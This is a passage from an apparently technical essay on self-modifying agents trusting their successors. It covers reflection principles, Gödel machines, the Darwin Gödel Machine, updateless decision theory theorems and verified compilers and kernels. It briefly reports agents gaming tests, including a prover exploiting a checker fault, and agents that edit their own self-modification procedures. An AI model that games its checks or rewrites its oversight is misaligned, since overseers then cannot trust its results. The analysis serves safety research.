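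3. Installing an update uses up one of the t + 1 updates, so they need Safe t v for every version v that v₀ may install.
4. The mechanism installs v only on a proof that LCA(t) implies Safe t v for every t.
5. By the reflection principle, LCA(t + 1) then gives Safe t v.
6. So LCA(t + 1) implies Safe (t + 1) v₀.

Steps 1 and 6 together show that LCA(t) implies Safe t v₀ for every t, which is the sentence v₀ requires of its successors. Reflection uses up one cardinal, and the update lowers the count by one, so the two numbers match again.

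LCA(3) is enough to show that v₀ is safe for three updates, because the proof about the next version applies with LCA(2) and shows that version is safe for two. The version after it is safe for one under LCA(1), and the last only has to behave well until someone would replace it. No one has to choose the number of updates in advance, because every proof is about an unspecified t. Each new version therefore requires a proof of the same sentence as the first, and its author can use the same argument. The new version may have a different replacement mechanism if its author can prove the sentence with that mechanism included.

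The dispute between Rogers and Demski depended largely on whether an agent has to satisfy its own proof requirement when it builds a successor. Here the requirement has become conditional, and v₀ satisfies it. But to conclude that the system is safe, somebody still has to believe LCA(t) for every t, which no version can prove for itself.

### How much the guarantee asks us to believe

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest discharging the assumption for every t at once by adding a *Mahlo cardinal* to standard set theory. This is an inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of inaccessible cardinals up to it equals the cardinal itself. Assuming that one exists is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible, but they point out that the assumption is not uncommon in set theory and that researchers have used it to justify features of other logical systems.

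The argument for the water tank's safety depends on large cardinals, though no physical object has to be that large, because they supply a consistent way to say that each layer of reasoning is trustworthy. The danger is that the assumption might turn out to be contradictory. Suppose that inner HOL could refute LCA(1). It could then prove "if LCA(t), then Safe t v" for every t above 0 and every v. The case t = 0 would still need a real proof, so the next version would behave safely until its own replacement. But its replacement mechanism could be worthless, and the version after that could flood the building.

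Nobody knows of such a contradiction, and the risk of one seems smaller than the risk of a bug in the checker. Several kernel bugs were found in Lean in the summer of 2026 alone, and a kernel has to check proofs about model polymorphism too.

The program that builds the reflective models consists of about 1,800 lines of ML, the language used to extend HOL4, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script. It proves reflection principles but doesn't include an operating system or an agent that replaces itself, which Fallenstein and Kumar left to future work. MIRI announced that the two would next use a grant from the Future of Life Institute to develop toy models of agents that reason by model polymorphism.

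Later work has gone in other directions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes a working system that accepts changes to itself only with proofs, but lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

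### Replacing the proof checker

The proof assistant Milawa lets users replace its whole proof checker if they prove, with the current checker, that every sentence provable with the new one is already provable with the current one. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis published a proof that Milawa is sound, down to the machine code that runs it.

Suppose the old checker needs a forty-line proof that 5 × 6 = 30, and the new one does the multiplication in a single step. The user proves that whenever the new checker accepts a multiplication, there is a full proof that the old one would accept. Once she has installed the new checker, she can prove in the same way that a third accepts no theorem that the second couldn't. The third therefore accepts no theorem that the first couldn't, so however many times she replaces the checker this way, every theorem has a proof that the original would have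 accepted.

This condition compares two checkers and doesn't involve truth, so Milawa never has to prove in its own logic that its theorems are true. But it swaps checkers because it has proved that the swap is harmless, so it still relies on that kind of theorem being true. The external proof of soundness justifies this step, much as the engineer with the simple update rule establishes once, from outside, that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. Milawa's rule is more permissive because it allows the checker to change.

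A Milawa-style agent can learn to check proofs faster, but it can never prove anything it couldn't already prove in principle. To adopt a new axiom, however obviously true, it would need someone else to install it. Fallenstein and Kumar propose a version of HOL with a different condition, that the new checker accepts only true statements. This would allow new axioms, but it requires the reflection principle and therefore the cardinals. They leave open how the two conditions compare in practice.

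Amin applies the first idea to a programming language. Her example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level runs the level below it, and a program can change the rules that the level above uses to run it. A *gate* at each boundary between levels accepts a change only with a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that the change is a conservative extension of the existing rules. Such a change may give meaning to new expressions but must not alter what the old ones do.

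The gate accepts a change that makes a number multiply its arguments when it is used in place of a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no proof to the contrary exists. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change. A gate's policy can also change, but only through the gate one level up.

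For A's tank, the safety of this approach depends on the first version, because the gate compares each new version with an earlier one. If the first version closes the valve when it should, every later version that preserves its behaviour will too, but the gate will also preserve any dangerous behaviour in the first version.

### Changing the assumptions about the agent

Some researchers trace the problem to how we describe reasoning agents. Philosophers and game theorists often use logics of knowledge, whose axioms commonly include that whatever an agent knows is true, and that if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, these axioms allow Löb's proof to be repeated with "knows" in place of "proves". The agent then knows every sentence, true or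 false. A similar argument applies to the usual logic of belief, which assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent.

Ahrenbach argues that people understand self-referential sentences well, in response to the objection that these logics were never meant to include them. He adds that game theorists already rely on such sentences when they define a fact as common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. He proposes two systems of axioms for knowledge and belief that block the proof. These systems can describe a self-aware agent without contradiction, but A would still need a procedure for approving updates.

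In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) makes the more radical suggestion that we stop reasoning about infinite collections. He calculates that the universe can be in at most 2^(10^124) different states over the next trillion years. Any statement about what an agent will do in such a universe then covers a finite number of cases, so one could in principle settle it by replacing "for every x" with a list of the cases and checking each. A theory of this kind is consistent and complete, and Gödel's argument doesn't apply to it.

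Hibbard recognises that the check is far too long to carry out, so his agents would also have to search for shorter proofs. A would then face its original problem again, because it would need to establish in advance that whatever B proves will be true. Hibbard explains that a finite theory can't express a statement about all its proofs, so he has removed the contradiction by removing the sentence that A needed to prove. The theory's consistency can reassure an engineer outside the system, but it gives a machine inside the system no new way to justify building B.

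### Gödel machines, with and without proofs

Safety is only one reason to require a proof before an update. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, requires a proof that the update is beneficial. In Hibbard's account, the machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can use any method. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it will bring a higher expected total reward, up to some final time, than keeping the present one. The machine switches to the new program when this search succeeds.

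Schmidhuber proved that such a switch is optimal in a particular sense. The present program could always decline the replacement and keep searching for a better one, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than that as well. This guarantee holds provided that the machine's axioms about the environment and its own hardware are true. For the guarantee to serve the owner, the reward also has to measure what the owner wants. If the machine earns a reward for each litre in the tank and loses nothing for a wet floor, a replacement that causes a flood can still be provably better by that measure.

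The theorem does not establish how often the search will succeed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving that a modification will help is impossible in practice for realistic systems. Their example is a programming agent built on a language model. Even a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful, may confuse the agent, depending on how the model was trained and what the task is, and no one has axioms from which to derive whether the tool will help.

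The *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with an experiment. It starts with a single programming agent, whose language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code. The system tests the modified agent on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked, but any agent in the archive can be.

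After 80 rounds, the system had raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are long out of date, so the improvement is more informative than the final scores. The improvement came from changes to the code around the models, such as better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own work. The system did worse when either the original agent wrote all the modifications or each agent could build only on the latest version.

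An agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because a mediocre version may contain an idea that proves valuable several generations later. As a result, being in the archive guarantees nothing about an agent, not even a minimum score. The best agent in the archive has done well on the tasks the system tried. Picking the highest scorer out of dozens also favours agents that happened to suit those tasks.

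Testing also has the problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 encountered in Lean, where exploiting a fault in the check earned the same reward as a real proof. A modified agent that makes the tests pass without solving the task will look like an improvement, and the system will tend to use it as a parent for new agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly limits the damage by letting agents rewrite their own code but not the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran it in a sandbox under human supervision, and any assurance that the agents would do no harm came from those precautions.

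*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that every self-modifying system needs something that its modifications leave unchanged, because otherwise nothing determines whether a new version is a continuation of the old one. The Gödel machine keeps the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks. In Fallenstein and Kumar's scheme, even the replacement mechanism can change, but each version must still prove the same sentence about Safe. If a version could redefine Safe, it could satisfy the rule with a trivial proof, so A should keep the definition where B can't edit it.

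More recent systems mostly change how the experiment selects between versions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This comes closer to what the original Gödel machine was supposed to prove, because the value of a modification depends partly on the later modifications it makes possible. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the agent in Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can even edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The simple update rule would forbid this, and these systems have no proof to replace the rule.

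A can rely on proof for some properties of B and on experiment for others. Suppose someone offers a version of B that predicts the demand for water better. Test results can support the claim that it wastes less water, which no one could prove. For every update, A can also demand a proof that the new version sends the command to close the valve at a fixed gauge level. That proof requires no reflection principle, and so no large cardinals. The checker and the part of the program that enforces the rule can stay fixed while the rest changes whenever experiments support an update.

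## Trusting the choices of agents that reason with probabilities

Someone who accepts an update because of test results is acting on probabilities, and an agent A can judge its successor B the same way. A can compare the results it expects if it changes B with those it expects if it leaves B alone, without needing a proof that all of B's actions will be good.

Demski and colleagues define a trustor, A, as trusting a trustee, B, if A does not prefer to modify B when given the chance. A and B are *agent-moments*, or agents at the time of a single decision, so A could be this evening's version of a machine and B tomorrow morning's. Whether A trusts B depends on which modifications are available. A might leave B alone if it could only switch B off, but not if it could correct B's map of the pipes.

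The definition also applies to trust between humans and AI systems. A human trusts an AI system if she has no reason to wish its builders had made it differently. An AI system trusts a human if it does not want to interfere when she decides to shut it down, which is a large part of what researchers call *corrigibility*. But the theorems so far cover only a single agent at different times, with unchanging goals.

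### What happens to Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem need not hold for probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Write P(X) for the probability that an agent gives to the sentence X, and suppose the agent can also reason about P. The counterpart of a reflection principle is then a sentence such as "if P(X) is at least 90%, then X is true". If Löb's theorem carried over, an agent that could prove this sentence could also prove X. But let X be "0 = 1":

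1. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that it gives "0 ≠ 1" a probability above 99%.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 1%.
3. The claim "P(0 = 1) is at least 90%" is therefore false, and the agent can prove that too.
4. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the agent can prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 90%, then 0 = 1".

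The agent has no proof that 0 = 1. Because its probabilities must add up to 1, it can also rule out giving 0 = 1 a high probability. The same argument doesn't work in the formal system T because, by Gödel's theorem, T can't rule out a proof of 0 = 1.

In return, the agent can know its own probabilities only approximately. An example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently give it 20%, because it would then be certain that the sentence was true, or 40%, because it would then be certain that the sentence was false. An agent that is slightly unsure of its own probabilities can give it a probability very close to 30%. The same doubt blocks Löb's proof, which has to go from "X is provable" to "it is provable that X is provable". With probabilities, that step loses a little certainty each time,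 so the argument never returns to the exact threshold it started from.

This removes an argument that A can't trust B, but it gives A no reason to trust B. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post on a logic of this kind by Paul Christiano and colleagues, says that the logic still lacked a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* faces a further difficulty because its argument for trust assumes that the successor always picks the action with the highest expected value. An agent that occasionally explores at random sometimes picks another action, but this exploration helps it judge actions that it would otherwise be certain not to take, as in the five-and-ten problem.

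### Choosing as if in advance

An agent can also distrust its later self because the two will judge the same action differently. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to modify itself to pay on heads.

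*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent judges every action by the probabilities it started with, as if it were choosing what to commit to before learning anything. It therefore pays the $10 without needing to force itself to.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, picking the response to its current observation with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole *policy* at once, which is a table with a response to every possible observation.

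The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mismatch. It knows these rules throughout.

If UDT 1.0 thinks its other instance is 80% likely to press red, it values red at 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green at 0.2 × 10 = $2, so it presses red. The other instance starts from the same beliefs and does the same, so the agent earns $5 when it could have earned $10. Its prediction was correct, so the result gives it no reason to change its mind. The same thing happens whenever it thinks the probability of red is above two-thirds.

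UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green both times. UDT 1.0 would also press green if nobody told it which attempt it was on, because a single decision would then determine both presses.

If the UDT 1.0 agent could also press green on its first attempt and rewire itself so that it must press green on the second, it would do so, because this is worth $10 and the best ordinary action is worth $4. By the definition above, the agent therefore doesn't trust its later self.

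### Three theorems

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which a UDT agent does not want to modify itself. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent's response to one or more observations. Each of these actions has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. An agent can therefore imitate any self-modifying policy by pretending to solder and then choosing the responses that real soldering would have forced.

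Any such theorem must assume that the environment is fair, since an environment that penalized agents for leaving their own code unchanged would give every agent a reason to change it. Penalizing an agent for walking east is fair, because it can walk in another direction, but penalizing it for being written in C++ is not.

Fairness is enough to ensure that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Fairness here means that a self-modifying policy and its imitation always have the same expected utility, so the agent can gain just as much without modifying itself.

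Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying. The agent makes one huge decision at the start, so it has no later decision to trust, and no powerful agent could realistically work out its response to everything in a single calculation. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Vingean principle*. Under this principle, the trustor can base its trust on more general facts about how the trustee decides, even if it can't predict what the trustee will do.

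UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it leaves later decisions for later. But any theorem about it has to exclude situations like the button example. The next theorem does so with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent as the one it actually takes. Two green presses are better than two red ones, so green would have to look at least as good as red at each press. But green looks worse, at $2 against $4, so the theorem doesn't apply.

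When Policy Coordination and fairness both hold, the proof is short. Suppose the agent strictly prefers soldering to pretending to solder. The imitation of its policy is equally good overall, so by Policy Coordination, pretending to solder looks at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the supposed preference.

Demski and colleagues call this coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable". It amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good, so the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could come to trust them.

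Their last theorem has the agent reason about its own way of deciding. Suppose the agent that runs A's tank can rewire the valve controller this evening to force a six-minute opening tomorrow morning. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification forces the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the agent would have opened the valve for six minutes anyway.
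- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent need not know which pair of evening and morning actions is best. But if it supposes that its morning action will be the one from the best pair, whatever that is, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair gives.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the morning action that scores best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that will be.

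The argument then goes as follows:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth as much as a particular pair of ordinary actions, namely pretending to rewire in the evening and opening the valve for six minutes in the morning.
2. This pair can't be worth more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary evening action, on the supposition that the morning action comes from the best pair.
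4. By Action Coordination, that morning action is the one that scores best by itself.
5. The agent is already certain that it will choose that action, so the supposition in step 3 adds nothing. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary evening action.

The agent reaches this conclusion without working out how long it will open the valve in the morning. In the button problem, the argument fails at step 4 because red scores best on its own, but the best pair is two greens.

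Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. For example, an agent might have a plan for the morning that it values at 80, but expect only 70 from whatever its morning self will work out. It would rather fix the plan now, even though its morning self might find the same plan or a better one. An agent that underrates its future thinking like this doesn't trust itself, and the theorem excludes it by assumption.

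The limits on self-modification are also severe. In Fallenstein and Kumar's scheme an update can replace the whole program, whereas here the agent can force only one response, and the attempt is sure to succeed. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax these limits considerably, but they suspect some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the effects of a permanent change within any finite time.

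Finally, the theorem rules out only a strict preference. The agent may still make a modification that doesn't affect its utility, and that modification could matter a great deal to A.

### Agents that have not finished thinking

The theorems also assume that the agent can reason about its own expectations without error. A real agent has limited time and is unsure even of things that follow from what it knows. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory for such agents, *logical induction*, in which an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and improves those probabilities over time. Nobody can exploit these probabilities indefinitely with a betting strategy that is easy to compute.

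This fits badly with UDT, which requires an agent to keep using the probabilities it started with. A logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything before it has done much computation, so it would be foolish to commit to them forever.

A variant of the coin problem illustrates what Demski and colleagues want instead. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They want an agent to treat its own later thinking the same way, ignoring its new conclusions only when it has a good reason to. They have ideas for achieving this but no theorem.

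*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace perfect self-knowledge with learning. The paper is anonymous and self-published, and nobody seems to have published a review of it, so its proofs need more caution than those it builds on. Its starting point is that errors in the five-step argument only add up, so if Faith in Joint Argmax falls short by ε and the other steps are exact, the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. The paper then has the agent face the same decision repeatedly, and argues that the agent's average error over all rounds so far tends to zero.

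An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it makes infinitely many errors. For example, if an agent makes an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error is 0.004 after 1,000 rounds and tends to zero over time. That may be acceptable if each mistake wastes a little water, but it is much less reassuring if a single mistake could permanently change the agent.

The basic result also needs conditions that exclude the button problem. One is that the agent's choice in one situation gives no information about its choice in the other. Another is that some action is best regardless of what the agent does in the other situation, which is true of neither button.

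The paper offers two ways to drop the requirement of independence. In one, the agent limits itself to cases where it can check that its chosen action is best whatever it does elsewhere. This still doesn't cover the buttons, and the agent may miss the best available outcome.

In the other, the agent commits to exploring. It tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, though in a shrinking share of the rounds, and would thus learn that two greens pay $10. Exploration was an obstacle in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, but here it provides the knowledge required for the proof. The agent needn't try any irreversible self-modification, because the harmless twin provides the same information. For the tank, however, trying every ordinary action would mean repeatedly opening the valve for nine minutes.

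The learning agent in this paper also estimates the value of each pair of actions and carries out the pair with the highest estimate. This seems close to the joint choice that Demski and colleagues criticised in UDT 1.1, although this agent learns the values from experience.

The paper keeps the fairness assumptions and the limit of one forced response per modification. It also assumes that the agent and its successor share the same probabilities, and leaves open what happens if the successor learns separately. Anyone who relies on somebody else's machine faces this unresolved case. In *Abram Demski*, a MATS description of research he supervises, Demski writes that there are "still fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

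One possible improvement is to let the agent's instances communicate. In the button problem, the first instance could leave a note that it had pressed green. The second would then have every reason to press green too, if it could believe the note. Demski (2025), in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, credits Garrabrant with the idea of using communication to strengthen the theorems. Demski's first proof sketch was incorrect, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version.

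All these results describe a decision procedure that some physical machine has to carry out. Demski and colleagues set aside the details of the hardware, provided it gives adequate guarantees of running the software faithfully.

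## Is the running program the one that was proved correct?

Suppose A has a proof that B's controller never lets the tank overflow. The proof is probably about a mathematical function that takes a gauge reading and returns a command, but a processor running machine code controls the valve. Someone has to write a program that implements the function, compile it and load it onto the processor. A mistake at any stage can produce a controller that the proof doesn't describe.

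Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, sometimes translate it incorrectly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with random programs, each of which has only one correct result under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the results differed. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of the GCC compiler, shipped with a release of Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger. A controller that keeps the valve open while the limit is greater than the level relies on this kind of comparison.

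### From a function to a program

The usual way to run a function defined in a proof assistant is to print it in the syntax of a similar-looking programming language. This step replaces a mathematical object with a set of instructions, and Harrison, the developer of HOL Light, called it "a glaring leap of faith".

*Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from Higher-Order Logic*, by Myreen and Owens, describes a translator that proves a theorem every time it runs, so the translation from logic to ML doesn't have to be taken on trust. This *certificate theorem* guarantees that if the ML program receives a value representing x, it finishes and returns a value representing f(x), where f is the original function in logic.

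The translator builds the theorem from the smallest parts of the function outwards. Suppose the function adds 5 to a number n, as a minute of inflow does to A's tank:

1. The program text "5" evaluates to the machine's representation of the number 5.
2. If the program variable n holds the representation of a number n, the text "n" evaluates to that representation.
3. So the text "n+5" evaluates to the representation of n + 5.
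4. So the program function with the body "n+5" turns the representation of any number n into the representation of n + 5.

A function that calls itself is harder to translate, because the translator needs a theorem about the function before it has finished translating the function. Myreen and Owens use the greatest common divisor as an example. To find the greatest common divisor of m and n, the function calls itself with n and the remainder of m divided by n, until the second number is zero. The translator assumes that this inner call returns the right result for those particular numbers. It then removes the assumption by induction, which works because the second number shrinks with each call. HOL supplies the induction rule because users have to show that a function terminates when they define it.

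Some functions have no sensible result for certain inputs. In HOL, the first element of an empty list is an unspecified value, but the translated program raises an error if it tries to take that element. The certificate theorem therefore covers only non-empty lists. If B's controller takes the latest reading from a list of measurements, its certificate carries a similar condition, and someone must prove that the list always contains a reading.

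If someone has already proved that the function is correct, combining that proof with the certificate shows that the program is correct too. The researchers did this for a sorting function that someone else had verified without planning to translate it. *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from HOL* (2012), a page that accompanies the paper, lists further examples, including the AES encryption algorithm, a test for prime numbers and a garbage collector. It also notes that the theorems cover only the program's syntax tree, not the text printed from that tree for an ordinary compiler to read.

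### From the program to the processor

CakeML's verified compiler fills that gap because it can start from the syntax tree inside the logic. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes how it translates a program through 12 intermediate languages to machine code. The correctness proof covers all programs, so nobody has to repeat it for each one. A faulty compiler could introduce errors into the CakeML compiler itself, so its developers had it compile itself inside HOL4. It can produce code for several kinds of processor, including ARM, x86-64 and RISC-V, according to *Misquoted No More* (2026).

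Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, carried the proof down to the processor's circuits. Their main example is a program that counts words:

1. They write a specification in HOL that relates the input text to the correct output.
2. They produce a CakeML program, with a theorem that it finishes and that its output meets the specification.
3. They run the compiler inside HOL4. The result is a theorem that, for this program, the compiler's output is one particular list of bytes.
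4. By the compiler's correctness theorem, those bytes do what the program does, provided that someone has loaded them properly and that the routines for reading and writing behave as modelled. The machine may also run out of memory and stop early.
5. They verify the machine code of the reading and writing routines, which removes most of the conditions in step 4. The input must now be no larger than about 5 megabytes.
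6. They verify a simple processor called Silver, described in the hardware language Verilog. However many instructions a program takes, the circuit reaches the matching state after some number of clock cycles.

These results combine into a single theorem that links the word-count specification to the circuit. Lööw and colleagues then loaded Silver's design onto a configurable chip and ran the word-count program, a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler. Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds.

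The proof checker is the most relevant of these for A, who relies on one to judge B's proofs. A checker running on Silver largely answers the sceptic whom Harrison couldn't satisfy, because it needs no operating system and theorems cover both its compilation and the processor's design. Milawa's soundness proof also extends to machine code, but doesn't cover the circuits that run it.

The final theorem allows the program to run out of memory. It guarantees that the program eventually halts and that whatever it has written is a beginning of the correct output, but the output is complete only if the program reports success. An incomplete output is harmless for a word counter, but suppose B's controller should output "open" and then, six minutes later, "close". If the controller runs out of memory in between, "open" is still a correct beginning, but the valve stays open and the tank is full two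 minutes after the valve should have closed. A therefore needs a proof that the controller has enough memory, or a valve that closes by itself when the controller stops.

Pancake, a language for device drivers whose compiler reuses the lower parts of CakeML's, has a similar condition. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports a theorem that the machine code has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the source program if there is enough stack space, the memory a program uses for its unfinished function calls. Under that condition, safety and liveness properties carry over to the machine code.

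### An assumption that no machine could meet

While proving the conditions in step 4, Lööw and colleagues discovered that some of them, about the alignment of memory addresses, were inconsistent. The same conditions were assumptions of the final theorem about the CakeML compiler. No machine could have satisfied them, so the theorem, as stated, guaranteed nothing about any real machine. The compiler itself wasn't wrong, and the mistake was easy to fix. But nobody had caught it before, and a proof checker accepts contradictory assumptions, as the faulty CombiBench problem showed.

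Testing also showed that a program can satisfy its correctness theorem while doing nothing useful. The first programs run on Silver failed because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. Checks at startup detected this and stopped the programs with an out-of-memory error, which the theorem allowed. The researchers have since changed the startup code so that it never reports this error.

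Lööw and colleagues' final theorem still depends on things outside the proof. The circuit description has to be printed as Verilog text, and a commercial tool has to convert that text into a configuration for the chip. The chip and its memory must work. In the laboratory, a Python script running under Linux on a separate ARM processor loaded each program and passed on its output, though they point out that something simpler could replace this setup. Despite these dependencies, they no longer need to trust a full operating system beneath the program or a model of a complicated commercial processor.

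Few projects connect all the layers. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) builds on CakeML to compile Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. According to the paper, the parts of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the proof assistant Rocq, have been verified, but a single theorem about the whole compiler was still in progress. Without that theorem, the proof of one part might assume something that another part doesn't provide.

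### What the seL4 proof covers

B's controller will probably share a machine with other software, such as a program that receives A's messages. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel with one of the most thorough correctness proofs of any software in practical use. The original paper, *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code implements an abstract specification, but assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct.

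Later proofs showed that the specification implies several security properties. According to an older copy of seL4's list of caveats, these are integrity (no program writes to memory without authority), confidentiality (no program reads memory without authority) and isolation between suitably configured programs. For example, if the message program has no authority over the controller's memory, it can't change the controller's limit from 100 to 120. The proofs also rule out classes of ordinary programming errors in the kernel, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

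On some architectures, seL4's developers have also removed the need to trust the compiler and linker. They use automatic tools to prove that the machine code from one particular compilation matches the C code, rather than proving the compiler correct for every program, as CakeML's developers did. This method, called *translation validation*, lets them keep an ordinary optimising compiler, but someone has to repeat the check whenever the code changes. Two of the tools, Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL, which checks the rest of the proof.

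seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, must be correct.
- **Boot code.** The proof starts once the kernel is in memory in a consistent state. About 1,200 lines of code have to bring it there.
- **Hardware.** The processor must match its formal model, stay within its operating conditions and be free from tampering.
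- **Caches.** The processor keeps copies of recently used data and address translations, and the kernel must manage them so that they don't affect its behaviour.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, but the proof assistant can't confirm that they listed all the necessary conditions.
- **Devices with direct memory access.** A network card, for instance, may write to memory without going through the processor. Such devices must be absent or must not misbehave, so their drivers need verification too.
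- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof doesn't cover information that leaks through how long operations take.

A might not care about the last item if the tank controller has no secrets, but would care if the machine held a secret key that authorises commands to the valve. Better kernel code can't close every such leak. Researchers who tested x86 and ARM processors found that some gave software no way to clear parts of their internal state, so one program could affect another's timing.

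A also has to check which version of the kernel B is using. The seL4 project warns that not every property is proved for every platform and configuration. According to its older list of caveats, only one ARM platform has the complete set of proofs. Someone who knows only that "seL4 is verified" could easily mistake a theorem about another platform for one about B's machine.

According to seL4's developers, their explicit list of the proof's assumptions means that people need to check only a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to question its assumptions first.

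### Where verified software has failed

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One bug made CompCert treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert generated instructions with numbers that were too big. The assembler, which converts the instructions to bytes, rejected them, as CompCert's developer had expected.

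Yang and colleagues found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that they found in every other compiler they tested. After the developer extended the verified part to cover more of the front end, the researchers tested a development version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. Random testing can't rule out remaining bugs, but the same method found hundreds in other compilers, so this is strong evidence that the proof made a practical difference.

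Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
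| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

The connecting code, called the *shim layer*, links the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server processed each client request as if it had arrived in one piece, so it crashed when it tried to interpret a partial one. Another bug let a client hide a second command inside a request.
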